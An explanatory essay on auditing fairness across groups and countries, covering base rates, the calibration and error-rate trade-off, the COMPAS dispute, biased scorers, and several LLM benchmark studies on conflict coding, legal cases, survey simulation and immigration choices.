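The base rate is the share of cases in which an event happens. Suppose a model reads the accounts of 1,000 firms in each of two countries and flags those it expects to default. Later, 200 firms default in country A and 400 in country B. The model distinguishes weak firms from sound ones equally well in both countries, and the developer can make the cutoff for B stricter or looser. The table shows country A and three possible cutoffs for B.

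| | Country A | B, flags as reliable as A's | B, same error rates as A | B, same number of flags as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms flagged | 250 | 600 | 375 | 250 |
| Flagged firms that default | 150 | 360 | 300 | 220 |
| Share of flags that prove right | 60% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| Sound firms wrongly flagged | 12.5% | 40% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Defaulting firms missed | 25% | 10% | 25% | 45% |

Only the last column has a group gap of zero, but with that cutoff the model misses 45% of the defaults in B and 25% of those in A, so a lender would get much less warning about B. The other two cutoffs produce gaps of 35 and 12.5 percentage points in how often the model flags firms. Those gaps might alarm an auditor, but they arise because B's firms default more often.

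### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so that 30% of the firms with a score of 30% go on to default. A fairness audit might also require the average score to be the same in both countries among firms that default, and the same among firms that don't. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet both of these conditions and be calibrated within each country only if the countries' default rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

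A little algebra shows why. Let p be a country's base rate, x the average score of its defaulting firms, and y the average score of its sound firms. In a calibrated model, the country's average score equals its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p.

If x and y are the same in both countries, this equation must hold for two different values of p. Subtracting one version from the other gives x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

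By the same equation, if two countries' true rates differ by 20 points, a calibrated model's average scores must also differ by 20 points. If an audit found no gap, the scores would have to be miscalibrated for at least one country. Kleinberg and colleagues note that equal average scores are often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

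Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no flags. If PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that prove right, then

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate).

When two countries have different base rates but equally reliable flags, they cannot have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate. For B's loosest cutoff in the table, the formula gives 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 40%.

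The conflict is mild when the groups' base rates are close. If the base rates are 10% and 12%, and in both groups 60% of flags are correct and 25% of true cases are missed, the false alarm rates are 5.6% and 6.8%. A developer who attributes a large gap in error rates to this conflict should therefore publish the base rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of this conflict is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared its ratings with arrest records from Broward County, Florida. The percentages below come from the published counts, and "higher-risk" means a medium or high rating.

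| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher-risk | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova showed why both descriptions of the data were accurate. If higher-risk ratings had been right 59% of the time for both races, lowering the false alarm rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who had a new arrest.

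That result shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, not that COMPAS was fair, and the harm depends on how courts use the ratings. If each higher-risk rating added a year to the defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not have been rearrested, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. The same COMPAS rating also meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Among defendants rated high-risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were rearrested within two years. A "severe" label could similarly mean different things for Italy and Canada.

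The arrest data had a serious flaw too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people with less than two years of follow-up, ProPublica had correctly dropped those with no new arrest but had kept 998 who had one. Removing these 998 people lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the share of ratings that proved right. The false alarm rate stayed the same because it uses only people with no new arrest. An error in the reference can therefore distort one fairness measure without affecting another.

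Even an accurate count of arrests would miss some crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the arrest record is biased. Countries' economic records can have the same problem. If a government quietly rescues failing banks, the country's recorded rate of bank failures will be too low, and an accurate model will appear to exaggerate the country's risk.

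### A scorer that misses more in one country

An automatic scorer can also hide a difference between countries in a model's outputs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about country A and 1,000 about country B, and 10% of those about A and 20% of those about B are harmful. The scorer catches 90% of the harmful texts about A but only 45% of those about B, perhaps because its developers trained it mostly on texts about A. It never flags a harmless text, so it flags 90 texts about each country.

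| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful texts the scorer catches | 90 | 90 |
| Measured rate | 9% | 9% |
| Harmful texts among the 910 not flagged | 10 | 110 |

The measured gap is zero, although the true rate is twice as high for B. Collecting more texts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

An auditor could find the error by having people rate a random sample of texts from each country without seeing the scorer's labels. With 200 texts per country, the raters would find about 20 harmful texts for A and 40 for B, and the auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking only the flagged texts would miss the error, because every flag is correct in both countries. The scorer's mistakes are all among the unflagged texts, of which about 1% are harmful for A and 12% for B. If the auditor already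 knows that flags are reliable, rating 100 unflagged texts per country gives at least as good a chance of finding the error.

The auditor can then correct the rates. In general,

measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

If there are no false alarms, the true rate is the measured rate divided by the catch rate, which gives 9%/0.90 = 10% for A and 9%/0.45 = 20% for B. The corrected rates are less certain than the measured ones because the catch rates come from small samples.

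Developers often report only how well a scorer agrees with people overall. In this example, the scorer agrees with people on 99% of the texts for A and 89% for B, so the overall figure of 94% conceals a 10-point gap. The developer should report agreement separately for each country and for harmful and harmless texts. Human raters can also be biased, so the auditor should use raters who know each country and hide the country's name where the text still makes sense without it.

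### Conflict reports from Nigeria and Cameroon

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested six models on descriptions of political violence and unrest. Each model sorted 1,000 events from each country into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The study compared the models' choices with those of coders at the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), which maintains a widely used record of conflicts. The researchers had trained two of the models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

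The category average in the table is the mean of the model's accuracy on each type of event, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Category average, Cameroon | Category average, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 66.8% |
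| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 67.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 59.1% |

All six models were more accurate on Nigeria, three of them by nearly 10 points. But Mistral, OLMo and Gemma had higher category averages on Cameroon, so the accuracy gap depends partly on which types of event were common in each country. The gap is weak evidence that these models understand Cameroon less well.

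Gemma's errors on battles are a clearer sign of a problem. It labelled 18.3% of Cameroon's battles and 11.3% of Nigeria's as violence against civilians, and in neither country did it label violence against civilians as a battle. An organisation that relied on it would count too many attacks on civilians, especially in Cameroon.

The study also compared events involving state forces with events involving other armed groups. In Nigeria, AfroConfliBERT labelled events involving state forces "violence against civilians" 31 points less often. Muki and Owolabi call this a severe selection bias, but the model's error rates were similar for both kinds of actor. It identified real attacks by state forces 4 points less often and wrongly applied the label to them 0.6 points less often, and neither difference was significant. Most of the 31-point gap must therefore already be in ACLED's labels.

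In Cameroon, the same model's gap was only 6 points, but the model wrongly labelled state forces' actions as attacks on civilians 8.4 points more often than other groups' actions, a significant difference. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would have been more worried about Nigeria than Cameroon, but the error rates give more reason to worry about Cameroon.

ACLED's labels show how coders classified the events they knew about. They don't cover unreported violence, and Muki and Owolabi cite earlier research on geographic bias in event data. The two models trained on ACLED data had an advantage because they had learned its coding conventions, along with any bias in them.

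### Cases at the European Court of Human Rights

*HALF* includes a legal test in which models read cases from the European Court of Human Rights and identify the relevant articles of the human rights convention. The test measures accuracy with an F1 score from 0 to 100 and compares scores between cases grouped by the state being sued and by the applicant's age and gender. A higher disparity means accuracy varied more between groups.

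| Model | Average F1 across groups of states | Disparity by state | Disparity by age | Disparity by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58.6 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| o4-mini | 52.6 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.0 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
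| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Disparities by state ranged from 5.6 to 10.6 points in the five larger models. The researchers describe these as the largest of the three disparities, but that is true only for Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini. In the other three models, the disparity by age was larger.

The disparity figure probably understates how far apart the groups of states are. For every model, it is about equal to the difference between the groups' average score and the worst group's score, as it would be if there were two groups. In that case, the two groups' scores would differ by twice the disparity. For o4-mini, the scores would be about 42 and 63.

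The Llama models have small disparities mainly because they do badly on nearly everything. On the benchmark's fairness scale for this task, which runs from 0 to 1, they score 0.75 to 0.78, while the larger models score 0.21 to 0.43. GPT-4.1 would still serve a lawyer better in either group of states, since it scored 53.8 on its worst group, while the best Llama model averaged 24.8.

The Court's record is the right reference for predicting the Court's decisions, but a much weaker measure of how often each state violates human rights, because it covers only cases that someone managed to bring. The cases against some states may also be harder to classify, which could lower a model's accuracy without any prejudice about the country. The researchers excluded predictions that named articles outside the permitted list, which could change the disparity if such predictions were more common for one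 group.

### Simulated answers to a misinformation survey

Some researchers use language models to simulate how people in different groups would answer a survey. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested this with three real surveys about false claims. They gave models each participant's demographic details, attitudes, habits and social contacts, and asked how strongly that person would believe each claim and how willing they would be to share it.

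| Survey | Participants | Correlation of belief and sharing, people | Same correlation, models | Variation in belief explained by profile, people | Same share, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, United States | 486 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate, United States | 377 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 708 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

The simulated answers were moderately correlated with the real ones but followed the profiles far too closely. The models gave too much weight to attitudes such as trust in science and very little to people's social contacts. This kind of error can exaggerate a group gap instead of hiding it. If a model overstates the effect of trust in science, people in a country where that trust is low will look more gullible than they are.

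Part of the contrast probably comes from the analysis. The researchers averaged many models' answers for each participant, which removes random variation, and compared that average with a single person's answers. People's answers would also look more predictable after averaging. In addition, the surveys used different claims and took place in different years, so we cannot cleanly compare South Korea with the United States.

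The reference data here are self-reports from volunteers in online panels. These volunteers may not represent their countries, and people who say they are willing to share a claim may not actually share it.

### Choosing between immigrants

The human reference in the fourth comparison is plainly biased. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) repeated an experiment in which Americans played immigration officials and chose between two invented applicants. They gave 10,000 pairs of applicants to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The applicants differed in country of origin, education, job, language skills and other features, and Mao and Zhao estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

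Their estimates imply the following chances of choosing an applicant from each country over an otherwise identical Indian applicant. A chance of 50% means no preference.

| Country of origin | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Poland | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Somalia | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |

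People were much less likely to choose the Iraqi applicant, GPT-3.5 was nearly neutral, and GPT-4 favoured the Iraqi. Mao and Zhao say that most of the country effects were not statistically significant, but five of the nine for GPT-4 were, including the preferences for applicants from Iraq and Sudan and the one against Mexicans. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about its criteria, its output suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. An auditor who relied on this answer would have expected a bias against applicants from Iraq and Sudan, whom GPT-4 preferred.

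The human choices measure the preferences of survey respondents playing a role, not who would do well in the United States or what real officials decide. A model that matched them perfectly would have reproduced the respondents' reluctance to admit Iraqis, so GPT-4 is not necessarily wrong where it differs from them. A better fairness standard would be that otherwise identical applicants have equal chances whatever their nationality. GPT-4 also violates that standard, but in a different direction from the respondents.

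### References for crises that never happened

A developer of economic scenarios can object that none of these methods applies, because an invented Italian banking crisis in a future quarter has no recorded outcome against which to check its risk multiple. This is true of any single scenario, so the auditor has to choose a substitute for the recorded outcome and justify it. Without a reference, the developer also cannot claim that equal figures for different countries are accurate.

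A past crisis is the closest substitute for an outcome. The auditor gives the model only the information available before the crisis, asks for scenarios, and compares them with what followed in each country. However, the model's training data may describe the crisis. Removing dates and names makes recall less likely, but it also removes the country label the auditor wants to test. Crises that happened after the model was trained avoid this problem, but there are few of them.

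The auditor can also test how often actual losses are worse than the model's figures. If a developer says a loss should occur in one quarter out of 20, about five of the 100 quarters in 25 years should have been at least that bad. The auditor can count these quarters for each country, but 100 quarters are too few for a precise comparison. If the true rates were 5% for Italy and 10% for Canada, the test would detect the difference only about 25% of the time, even if the quarters were independent. In practice, bad quarters come in clusters and often affect several countries at once.

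Measures of exposure, such as foreign debt or dependence on imported gas, are available for every country. Comparing the model's figures with these measures can show whether the figures are higher where a given shock should do more damage. This comparison is better for checking the order of countries than the exact losses.

Economists could also rate the model's scenarios for plausibility and severity, with the country's name hidden where possible. Their ratings would show whether the model's "severe" scenarios are equally severe for Italy and Canada, though experts may share the model's assumptions because they read the commentary it was trained on. Regulators publish their own stress scenarios, but these reflect policy choices about severity that may differ between countries. The IMF's projections would be a poor reference for Soleimani's scenarios, because the prompts already contain them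 and a crisis scenario is supposed to depart from them.

Recorded outcomes and human judgements can disagree. A model might understate Italy's risk compared with past crises and overstate it compared with expert ratings. If an audit publishes both comparisons for each country, with the reasons for trusting each reference, a bank can judge which one fits its use of the figures.
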